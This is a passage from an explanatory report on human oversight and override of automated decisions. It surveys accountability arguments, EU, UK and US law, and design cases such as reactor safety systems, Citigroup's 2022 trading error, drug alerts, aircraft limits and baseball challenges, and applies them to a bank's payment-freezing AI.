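Accountability is the usual reason for a bank to keep human reviewers even when its AI is more accurate without them. Someone who loses a job or a benefit is owed reasons, and somebody should face consequences if the reasons are bad. Nobody can dismiss or cross-examine software. If no person controlled the decision either, philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, and giving a person authority over the decision is meant to close it.

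*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises two conditions for meaningful human control that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set in 2018. The system must respond to the relevant human reasons, and its behaviour must be traceable to people who can understand their role and bear responsibility for the results. Neither condition strictly requires a person to approve each decision.

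That argument has a gap, because an organisation can be held responsible for its machines even if no employee looked at the case, as is now happening to Uber. The benefit of a reviewer is that somebody has considered the particular driver or customer and can explain the outcome. That benefit disappears if the reviewer didn't really consider the case.

Ben Green, who studies technology policy, makes a harsher criticism in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that they often give people a job that, on the evidence, they cannot do reliably. An agency can then defend a flawed or controversial algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, so the oversight duty makes the system look legitimate without improving it. LOTI's *Humans in the Loop*, a work on what council officers should do when services run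 on AI, cites his criticism as a reason to doubt the usual assurances.

Green would shift the burden of proof to agencies. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then accept or reject the plan.

His claim that people oversee algorithms badly fits most of the mid-Atlantic judges but not the judge in Dane County, whose decisions were better than the algorithm's recommendations. His claim about legitimacy is stronger, because the law can give organisations a reason to add a person to the process even if that person contributes nothing. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, explains that human review helps determine whether a decision counts as "solely automated", so an organisation that adds a person may escape the stricter rules for solely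 automated decisions.

Green's remedy is limited because officials who approve a system in advance cannot foresee every way it will fail. A clerk may be the first to notice that it has started freezing every payment to a new housing charity. Officials can require evidence before approving a system and also have people review individual cases. But Green's objection does rule out treating the existence of a reviewer as evidence that a system is safe.

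In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Elish worries that the person reviewing an automated system will take the blame for failures they had little control over. She calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they shield the technology and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the driver.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was in control, and was relying on the driver to step in. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

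The safety driver wasn't blameless, since she could have watched the road. But Uber chose to make one person's attention the last safeguard, and people find it hard to stay alert while a machine does nearly everything. Elish objects to holding people responsible for more than they control, not to human authority itself. On that principle, a bank clerk who has a minute per case could fairly be held responsible for skipping a check she had been told to make, but not for missing a fraud that nothing on her screen revealed. The bank would be responsible for the time limit and for what the screen showed her.

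The same thing can happen between companies. The Joint Committee on Human Rights says powerful technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations using their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to spot the risks. A small employer that bought a hiring tool could then become the crumple zone, bearing liability for harm the tool causes.

Much of this disagreement eases once an organisation decides what a reviewer is for. In a 2023 paper, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues point out that people serve different purposes in automated systems. Some are there to correct errors, others to justify decisions, to answer for them or to slow the process down. The best person for one role may be wrong for another. A fraud investigator may be good at catching errors, while the manager who set her workload is the right person to answer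 for the results.

### What the law assigns

Most legislators have avoided choosing a single holder. The table below covers the main civilian rules as of December 2026, including the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

| Rule | Who gets the power | Time limit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Staff chosen by the organisation using the system | None for overrides in general | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
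| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | The person affected can require a human at the organisation to intervene | One month to report on the request, extendable by two | In force, with amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act, section 80 | The person affected, as in the EU | None in the section, but ministers can add one | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decisions | The consumer can opt out, unless the business offers an appeal to a human | 15 business days to honour an opt-out | Duties start on 1 January 2027 |
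| Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024 | A person with an adverse decision can appeal | None for the human review | Legislators postponed the start to June 2026 |

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides oversight duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Under Article 14, the provider of a high-risk system must build it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act requires these abilities only as "appropriate and proportionate", so they will vary from one system to another.

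Article 26 then requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. McClune complains that nobody says exactly who this person is. The article specifies no job title, but by requiring authority it excludes a clerk who may only forward complaints. Neither article gives the person affected a right to override the decision.

Remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, has a stricter rule. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. In terms of the bank example, the most important requirement is that they verify it separately. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check if they consider it disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty.

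Article 26 also contains a rare deadline. When police use such a system on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect, they generally need authorisation from a court or an administrative authority whose decision is binding. They must request it beforehand or within 48 hours. If this independent body refuses, it overrules both the system and the police, who must stop using the system at once and delete the data.

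None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, for example in hiring or credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging whether someone is creditworthy but excludes detecting financial fraud. A bank's payment-freezing AI would therefore normally fall outside Article 14 even after 2027.

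### Article 22 of the GDPR

Data protection law is more likely to cover the bank. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. A freeze that blocks a house purchase might qualify, but one that delays a takeaway order is very unlikely to.

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) states that such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side of the case and challenge the outcome. The GDPR article granting these rights sets no deadline, but the regulation's general rule on requests gives the organisation a month to report what it has done, which is too slow for someone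 who needs a decision changed within days.

European data protection authorities wrote in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, so adding a token reviewer does not exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

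The court's reasoning matches Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. The bank had formal authority over the loan, but where the score settled the outcome, the court treated whoever produced the score as making the decision. A credit bureau may therefore have to offer human intervention itself, even though it never meets the applicant and doesn't grant loans.

In one enforcement case, the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. It found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud or for low customer ratings, and had permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," said the authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, as quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Under that standard, review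 comes before a driver loses income. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed the fine, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The wording of the GDPR may change. European authorities have read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains, and the European Commission tried to move away from that reading. Its Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package to cut businesses' compliance costs, proposed changes to both the GDPR and the AI Act. Only the AI Act changes have become law. *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026) announced the member states' position on 21 October, and *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (White) reported that negotiations with the other EU institutions would follow. The existing Article 22 applies until the institutions agree.

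### The United Kingdom

Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the UK's move from a general ban with exceptions to a general permission with safeguards. Since 5 February 2026, an organisation may make most significant decisions about people by machine alone, but it must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still largely apply to sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

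While Parliament was debating the bill, Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected that the bill would remove people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement. People would still have a right to involve a person afterwards, but it helps only those who use it. However, a fast automated decision with a good appeal might serve many people better than a slow human one, depending on how the appeals work in practice.

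The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't define "meaningful", but it lets ministers decide which cases count, subject to Parliament's approval. Ministers can also decide how and when organisations must provide the safeguards, so they could set a deadline later without a new Act.

Two special regimes apply different tests of human involvement. Police can withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement, even if the suspect hasn't asked for this or doesn't know about it. For the intelligence services, a decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An official's formal power to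 intervene is therefore enough to take a decision outside that definition, even if the official never uses it.

A further clause, which could affect British banks, bars an organisation from making a significant decision by machine alone if it relies on a new legal ground for using personal data called a "recognised legitimate interest". This ground covers purposes such as preventing crime. A bank that freezes a house deposit on this ground would probably need a person meaningfully involved in the freeze itself. If the bank relied on its contract with the customer instead, it could let the AI act alone and offer human intervention afterwards.

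Organisations still lack final guidance on much of this. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a consultation on 31 March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming on 13 November. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a statutory code is also in preparation. In its existing advice, *Human review*, the regulator asks for reviewers with appropriate knowledge, experience, authority and independence. A law firm's note published by Chambers, a legal directory, gives employers a useful test: a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it.

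The Joint Committee on Human Rights states in its report of 14 September 2026 that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop'" does not amount to meaningful involvement. The committee thinks a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer also needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

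The committee would also give some power to an outside body. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, reports that the committee recommends prior approval for high-risk systems and an independent regulator able to pull systems off the market. This is close to the advance check that Green wants, and it would add to individual review. These are recommendations to the government, not law.

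### California and Colorado

California's privacy regulator has come closer than most to defining meaningful human review. Its rules cover businesses that use automated technology to fully or substantially replace human decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. To count as involved in a decision, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Someone who clicks "approve" without reading the output fails the second requirement, even if their job is to review it.

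From 1 January 2027, consumers will generally be able to opt out of such automated decisions. This gives the person affected an override right, but it only removes the machine from the decision and doesn't guarantee a different result. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. Some hiring and work-allocation tools are also exempt from the opt-out. Many businesses may prefer to offer the appeal, because they can keep using the machine for everyone who doesn't appeal.

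Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was narrower. As passed, it let a person appeal an adverse decision, such as one about a loan or a job, with human review if technically feasible. A deployer could refuse the appeal if delay might endanger the person's life or safety. The legislature later postponed the start from February to June 2026 and came under pressure to replace the Act, so the 2024 text is better evidence of how legislators think about appeals than of what a Colorado company must do today.

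### Weapons

Military rules give the power to commanders and operators but define it loosely. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator may activate a weapon that then selects and attacks targets without a person approving each one, as long as the design, testing and training allow for that judgment.

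The directive also requires senior officials to review many kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use in the field, though the department can waive this in cases of urgent military need. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or seek further input from the operator. The directive sets no fixed time limit, so the limit comes from the commander's plan for each mission.

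British policy uses a similarly flexible phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement". A witness at a UK Parliament committee hearing thought it might win wider support, but said it still needed working through. Some flexibility is justified, because a ship's defences may have seconds to stop a missile while planners may have days to choose a building to strike. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a government has broken the rule.

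Promises between governments are weaker still. In November 2024 the White House published a statement that Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's published account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That wording doesn't specify which decisions it covers or who must be able to stop them. Even Bessent's version requires only that humans be involved, so an officer who drew up a target list the day before an attack would count, even without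 being able to call the attack off.

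## Setting the conditions: what can be overridden, and how hard it should be

Laws such as the EU AI Act require that somebody can override a system, but they mostly leave the conditions open. Organisations still have to decide whether people may start an action, stop it or both, and whether people may dismiss the system's warnings. They must also decide what counts as a good reason to overrule the system, how far a person may change the result, and how often.

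### Starting a safety action and cancelling it

A nuclear reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down or pump emergency cooling water into it without waiting for an operator. Operators can also start these actions, but the design makes them harder to stop once they have begun.

Under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007), agency staff check that safety systems have "seal-in" features, which keep a protective action going until it is complete, even if the signal that started it disappears. Without a seal-in, a pump might stop because a pressure reading briefly recovered.

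*Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), recommends that protective actions started manually, like those started automatically, run to completion. It also recommends that the manual controls depend on as little equipment as possible, so that they still work when other equipment has failed.

Operators at the Salem plant in New Jersey used those controls to shut the reactor down by hand on 22 and 25 February 1983, after the automatic shutdown failed. Both times, two circuit breakers did not open, which the NRC's *Issue 75* attributes to worn and badly maintained relays.

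The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows the danger of letting people override automatic safety systems. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor began losing cooling water. Emergency pumps started automatically about two minutes later, but a gauge indicated that the system held too much water, and the operators had been trained to fear overfilling it. Within a few minutes they shut off one pump and throttled the flow from another. About half the core eventually melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been minor if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

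The NRC sent nine bulletins to power plants between April and July that year, according to its *Task II.K*. Among other things, it told operators to leave automatic safety systems running unless keeping them on would make the plant unsafe.

IEEE 603, the standard the NRC's staff apply, lets operators intervene deliberately despite the completion rule. The rule mainly prevents a safety action from stopping by itself or because someone let go of a button. A seal-in alone would not have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island, where the operators reduced the cooling on purpose.

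The argument for making cancellation hard is that cancelling a necessary safety action can cost far more than allowing a needless one. If a needless action costs $1 million and cancelling a necessary one costs $1 billion, an operator should cancel only when the chance that the action is necessary is below about one in a thousand. Few people could be that sure while reading confusing gauges in the first minutes of an emergency.

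The argument fails if the safety action can itself do serious harm, as stopping a patient's drug infusion might.

Reactor designers also let operators prevent some needless actions in advance. For example, a low reading that would normally signal danger may be expected during start-up, so an operator can bypass that trigger. The bypass must end automatically when conditions change, so nobody has to remember to switch the protection back on. The NRC's guidance gives the operator no role in removing the bypass.

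### The Citigroup order of 2 May 2022

Trading firms use hard blocks, which the trader cannot override, and soft warnings. An error at Citigroup's London trading arm set off hundreds of messages at once, most of them soft warnings. The account below mostly follows the *Final Notice* (2024) in which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's markets regulator, explained why it was fining the firm.

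On the morning of 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge part of a client's order. A tool for building baskets of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order directly into the order system. The trader entered 58 million in the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for the value in dollars. At almost $7,700 a unit, this created an order for $444 billion, spread over 349 different shares in 13 countries.

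The trader checked the total, but a data feed was also down. The field the trader looked at multiplied the number of units by a price, and without the feed the price defaulted to −1. The screen therefore showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected to see.

At 08:56 a box appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible. Reading them all would have meant scrolling through 40 screenfuls. The box had two buttons, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader pressed the override button without scrolling down.

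After its own investigation, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British banks, reported in its *Final Notice* (2024) that 65 of the 711 warnings came from hard blocks. The hard blocks cancelled 58 of the share orders, worth $248 billion. A second box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Other checks stopped seven more orders, and $189 billion reached an algorithm meant to sell the shares in small pieces over the day. As it sold them, automatic limits suspended orders worth $163 billion.

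The people watching were less effective. The team that normally monitored such orders had handed over to another desk because of staff leave. That desk did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders, and instead called other traders and read newswires to find out why the market was falling. A third team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, emailed about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

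The trader noticed at 09:07 that the desk's risk figures looked wrong, and cancelled the order at 09:10 after several attempts. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares. One index of European shares had fallen just over 4% below its previous close. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades, and the two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

Both regulators emphasized that the London system had no hard block to cancel a basket whose total value was too high. Citigroup's New York desk had had such a limit since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup added it 11 days after the accident.

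Other limits existed but were too loose. A hard block applied only to orders above $2 billion in a single share. The firm cut that threshold to $250 million within days. Another control suspended sales of a share if its price moved too far. Citigroup had relaxed that limit from 5% to 15% at the start of the COVID pandemic and had not reviewed it since.

There had also been signs that the soft warnings were not working. In August 2020 the firm's auditors found that managers in the region were not monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override them. That November, a trader closed a pop-up that pointed to a real problem, and said traders saw that pop-up often. The PRA concluded that traders could easily click through the alerts.

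Fewer warnings might have helped more, since most of the 711 described the effects of one typing error on individual shares. A soft warning with a threshold of $100 million for the whole basket did go off, but it gave no figure because of the missing data. A single line with the figure of $444 billion might have stopped the trader, though the trader did click past a box that gave the total as $196 billion.

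A hard block works well here because nobody on that desk had a legitimate reason to sell $444 billion of shares at once. The New York limit was almost 70 times the size of the intended order, so it would rarely have blocked a genuine order.

### A drug alert that few doctors could ignore

A drug combination that is usually dangerous may be right for a particular patient. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole can strengthen warfarin's blood-thinning effect enough to cause serious bleeding, but a patient on warfarin may have an infection that needs this antibiotic.

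In 2010, Strom and colleagues published a randomised trial of an alert designed to stop doctors ordering the two drugs together. It involved 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. One group got a "nearly hard stop", which meant they could continue with the order only by calling the pharmacy, as HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* explains. The control group kept the standard practice, which HCPLive describes as a pop-up that was easy to override.

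The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. The alert made the desired response about four times as common.

The university's review board nevertheless stopped the trial after about six months. Four patients in the hard-stop group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, said none of them came to harm.

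If clinicians in the hard-stop group had responded like the control group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have succeeded instead of 111. The alert therefore seems to have prevented about 85 orders and caused four delays, or one delay for every 21 orders prevented. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many of the 85 patients would have bled, which the trial was not designed to measure. The review board could see the delays, but nobody could identify a patient who had avoided a bleed because of the alert.

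The low success rate in the control group is typical of soft warnings. Clinicians ignore many of them, especially those that seem clinically unimportant, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016). In a 2020 review of 23 studies, Poly and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of prescription alerts. In 2024 Felisberto and colleagues pooled studies of drug-interaction alerts and estimated that clinicians overrode about 90% of them.

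The share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100% across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, so the earlier figures don't mean that clinicians are usually wrong to dismiss an alert. When nearly every override is appropriate, the hospital should remove or refine the alert. A hard block would only force people to phone the pharmacy about orders that were fine.

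Citigroup's missing limit and the drug alert therefore call for different designs. A hard block works well when legitimate exceptions almost never occur or can safely wait. If exceptions are real and urgent, people need a way to override the block quickly at any hour. The pharmacy call was meant to provide this, but four patients still waited too long.

### Aircraft that limit their pilots

Aircraft makers have disagreed for decades about whether to let pilots exceed a computer's limits. On modern Airbus aircraft, the pilot's stick sends commands to computers, which normally impose hard blocks on stalling, banking beyond 67 degrees or manoeuvring so hard that it might damage the aircraft's structure. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel pushes back when the pilot banks beyond about 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder. This is similar to the stiffening steering wheel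 that Inagaki and Sheridan suggested for cars.

Hard limits can help in an emergency. An Airbus pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will find the steepest safe climb. A pilot without those limits has to judge how hard to pull, and may stall the aircraft or pull too gently.

The disadvantage is that the limits depend on sensor data. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising from Singapore towards Perth when one of its three air-data units began producing false spikes in its data. The spikes falsely indicated that the nose was dangerously high relative to the airflow, so the flight computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall. The captain pulled back on the stick, at first without effect.

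The aircraft dropped 650 feet, and then another 400 feet in a second dive less than three minutes later. People who weren't wearing seat belts hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 of them seriously. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia.

Australian investigators traced the dives to the faulty unit and a flaw in the way the flight computers filtered its data. They knew of no similar case in more than 28 million hours of flight by A330s and the closely related A340s. The hard limits may well have prevented more accidents over that time than they caused. This is difficult to confirm because nobody records the stalls a limit prevented, and comparisons with Boeing aircraft are complicated by the many other differences between the two makers' designs.

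One remedy is to withdraw a hard block when the sensors disagree, as Airbus aircraft already do in some situations. But people who are used to the block may be badly prepared when it disappears. In 2009, ice clogged the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic. The computers switched to a mode without the normal stall protection. The crew then pulled the aircraft into a stall, and all 228 people on board died.

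### Grounds for overruling the machine

Even when people can override a system's decision, an organisation may restrict the reasons for doing so. It could ask reviewers to judge the case afresh, disregarding the system's decision, or let them override the decision only if it is clearly wrong.

Courts have long faced a similar choice. In the United States, an appeal court usually decides questions of law afresh but accepts a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong. This is partly because the trial judge saw the witnesses, while the appeal judges have only the written record. By the same logic, a reviewer should defer to the machine when both have the same file, and judge afresh when the reviewer has better evidence.

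The costs of the two possible errors determine how sure the reviewer should be. Let p be the probability that the machine is wrong, given everything the reviewer knows. As before, Lw is the gain from correcting a wrong decision and Lr is the loss from spoiling a right one. Overriding is worthwhile if

p·Lw > (1 − p)·Lr, which means p > Lr / (Lw + Lr).

At the bank, a wrongful freeze costs £20 and a released fraud costs £1,000, so a clerk should release a payment only if there is at least a 98% chance that it is legitimate (1,000 / 1,020). The clerks in the original example were right in only 95% of their releases.

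By contrast, on the same figures, halting a payment that the AI has let through is worthwhile if the chance of fraud is above about 2% (20 / 1,020). So the bank has good reason to let staff halt payments on suspicion but require strong evidence before they release one. The reactor rules are lopsided for the same reason.

Under a "clear error" rule, a reviewer who starts from the machine's answer and looks for an obvious mistake may never form an independent view, so a subtle error that affects thousands of cases could get through every review. To reduce that risk, the bank could have clerks record their own view of a payment before they see why the AI froze it, and only then apply the 98% standard.

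Many organisations also require written reasons for an override. This discourages overrides on a whim and gives engineers a record of what the machine missed. But if reviewers have to write reasons only when they disagree with the machine, they may stop overruling it, like the housing clerk who never overruled a score.

Requiring written reasons may also change little, because people soon learn which phrase to write if any reason is accepted. A 2011 Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for many defendants whom a risk tool rated low or moderate risk, but judges could depart from it by giving a reason. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found in 2018 that bail decisions changed markedly at first, but that judges gradually returned to their earlier habits.

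A better form would ask for the fact that the AI lacked, such as "customer confirmed the new address by phone", which a manager can check later. The bank could also ask clerks to give a short reason for a random sample of the freezes they leave in place, so that agreeing with the AI isn't always less work.

### Letting people make small changes

Another option is to let people change the machine's answer, but only by a little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in experiments published in 2018. Participants forecast high-school students' percentile scores, from 1 to 100, on a standardised maths test. They could use a statistical model's forecasts or their own. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and paid them more for accurate forecasts.

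When participants had to accept the model's forecasts unchanged, only about a third chose to use it. About three-quarters did when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentiles. In a second experiment, roughly 70% chose the model whether they could adjust its forecasts by up to ten, five or two percentiles, compared with a little under half of those who could not adjust them.

People seem to have cared much more about having some control than about how much they had. This helps designers, because a small adjustment can do only limited damage. If a person moves a forecast by at most d, its error grows by at most d. With a limit of two percentiles, even someone who always adjusted in the wrong direction could raise the model's average error only from 17.5 to 19.5 percentiles.

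The participants who could make changes also produced better forecasts on average, mainly because fewer of them ignored the model altogether. The experiments therefore support bounded changes as a way to get people to use a good model, but they don't show that people's small corrections improve its forecasts. A control that satisfies people while hardly affecting the result is also uncomfortable, because people affected by a decision who hear that a human can change it would reasonably expect that person to be able to change it by more than two percentiles.

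Bounded changes also can't correct large errors. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema tonight. If he has just broken his leg, lowering the prediction by two points won't help, and it needs to be thrown out. A system with bounded changes therefore needs a separate way to override the prediction when it leaves out a decisive fact.

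A yes-or-no decision can't be adjusted slightly, but an organisation can limit the stakes instead. The bank could let a clerk release £250 of a frozen payment straight away while the rest waits for a fuller check, so the most it could lose through the clerk's mistake is £250.

### Rationing challenges

Major League Baseball limits the number of unsuccessful challenges. Since the 2026 season, players have been able to challenge an umpire's decision on whether a pitch was a ball or a strike. A camera system then measures the pitch against the strike zone and makes the final decision. This reverses the roles at the bank, since a human decides first and the machine corrects the human.

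Each team starts a game with two challenges, and only the batter, pitcher or catcher can make one, according to the *ABS Dashboard* on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site. A team keeps its challenge if the machine overturns the call and loses it if the umpire was right, as Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* explains. A team can therefore keep correcting bad calls until it has been wrong twice, and it can get more challenges in extra innings.

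Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The machine overturned 5,686 of the challenged calls, or 54%. Players challenge only a small selection of calls that they think are mistaken, so this figure doesn't measure how often umpires are wrong overall.

Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers crouch directly behind the plate, and their better view probably explains part of their lead. Skill varied a great deal even among catchers. J.T. Realmuto of Philadelphia won 81% of his challenges, while William Contreras of Milwaukee, who made more than any other catcher, won 57%.

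Because challenges are limited, players have to weigh using one now against saving it for later. Suppose overturning a call is worth V runs and keeping a challenge for later is worth K runs. A player with probability p of being right should challenge if p·V is greater than (1 − p)·K. If V is 0.2 and K is 0.1, p must be above one third. By the last inning K is close to zero, so even a doubtful challenge makes sense. A success rate near 50% therefore doesn't show that players are challenging too often.

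Some teams used their limited challenges much better than others. The Associated Press reported Baseball Savant's estimate that challenges gained Cincinnati 16.8 runs over the season and lost Cleveland 13.4. Aaron Boone, the Yankees' manager, described using challenges as a new skill for players to learn.

This kind of ration suits baseball because the league gets the machine's verdict within seconds and treats it as correct. The bank may not learn for weeks that a released payment was fraudulent, and it may never learn that a payment it kept frozen was legitimate, so it could not tell a clerk in time whether she had used up her allowance.

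Sharing an allowance can also be unfair. A batter may be unable to challenge a terrible call because teammates have wasted both challenges. That is tolerable in a game, but a customer shouldn't lose the chance to contest a freeze because other customers made unfounded complaints. Rationing safety stops would be worse, since a worker who has twice stopped a machine for no reason may later be the only one to notice a real danger.

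### Conditions for the bank

Any of the bank's employees can halt a payment on reasonable suspicion. The payment then stays halted until a reviewer completes the release check, so a second employee can't cancel the halt with one click. If managers bypass the AI during a fault, the bypass ends automatically when the fault clears, as it would on a reactor.

Releasing a payment becomes harder as the possible loss grows. The percentages in this table come from the formula for p, with invented costs.

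| Loss if the payment is fraudulent | Cost of a wrongful freeze | Certainty needed to release | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| £50 | £20 | 71% | One clerk's own judgement |
| £1,000 | £20 | 98% | One clerk, after phoning the customer |
| £30,000 | £200 | 99.3% | Two reviewers who judge separately, after a call |

The phone call in the middle row should be enough. In the earlier example, staff who made these calls would release 560 legitimate payments and six fraudulent ones out of 1,000 frozen, so about 99% of their releases would be correct. They must call the number already on file, because a thief could have supplied a new one.

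The bank uses hard blocks in only two places. No one can release a batch of payments with a single click, which rules out anything like Citigroup's "Override soft warnings" button. And no clerk can release money to an account that another bank has confirmed as fraudulent. These confirmations are sometimes wrong, so a duty manager who can lift the block is available day and night. For every other freeze, the clerk sees one warning with the amount and the main reason at the top.

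A clerk who releases a payment after a call writes down the new fact that justified it. While the check is under way, she can let up to £250 through if the customer needs money urgently and she has no specific sign of fraud. The bank doesn't limit the number of releases or customers' requests for review. A clerk worried about reaching a limit would have one more reason to leave an honest customer's payment frozen.

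## Setting the time allowed for an override

The bank's clerks must phone the customer before they release a £1,000 payment, and the call only helps if it comes in time. If a customer's house purchase completes at two o'clock, releasing the payment at four is too late.

For an override to work, the reviewer has to notice the case, understand it, decide and act, and the action then has to take effect, all before the harm occurs. If H is the time between the machine's decision and the harm, the time budget is

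notice + understand + decide + act + take effect < H.

The left-hand side is the latency. Suppose the AI freezes a house deposit at 11:00 and the purchase falls through at 14:00, so H is 180 minutes. The case waits in a queue for 90 minutes before a clerk notices it. She needs 30 minutes to read the file, reach the customer and press "release", and the money takes another 10 minutes to arrive. The total is 130 minutes, which leaves 50 to spare. If the case waits in the queue for 170 minutes instead, the money arrives 30 minutes late, and a clerk who worked twice as fast would still miss the deadline.

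A clerk has much less time to override the AI when it wrongly lets a payment through. Most British bank transfers arrive within seconds, and a thief can move the money on within minutes. The clerk's right to halt such a transfer is useless unless the bank delays the payment long enough for her to act.

### Three ways to arrange the timing

Waiting for a person can also do harm, so the designer has to compare the length of the wait with how soon a wrong action would cause harm and how soon inaction would.

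If a wrong action would do harm before anyone could correct it, but the case can safely wait, a person should approve the action first. If the case can wait only for a limited time, and the machine is usually right, a veto window may be better. If waiting would do harm before a person could respond, the machine has to act and a person review the result afterwards. Reviewing afterwards also suits decisions that are easy to undo.

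| Arrangement | If the reviewer is late | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Nothing happens | Releasing a frozen £30,000 payment |
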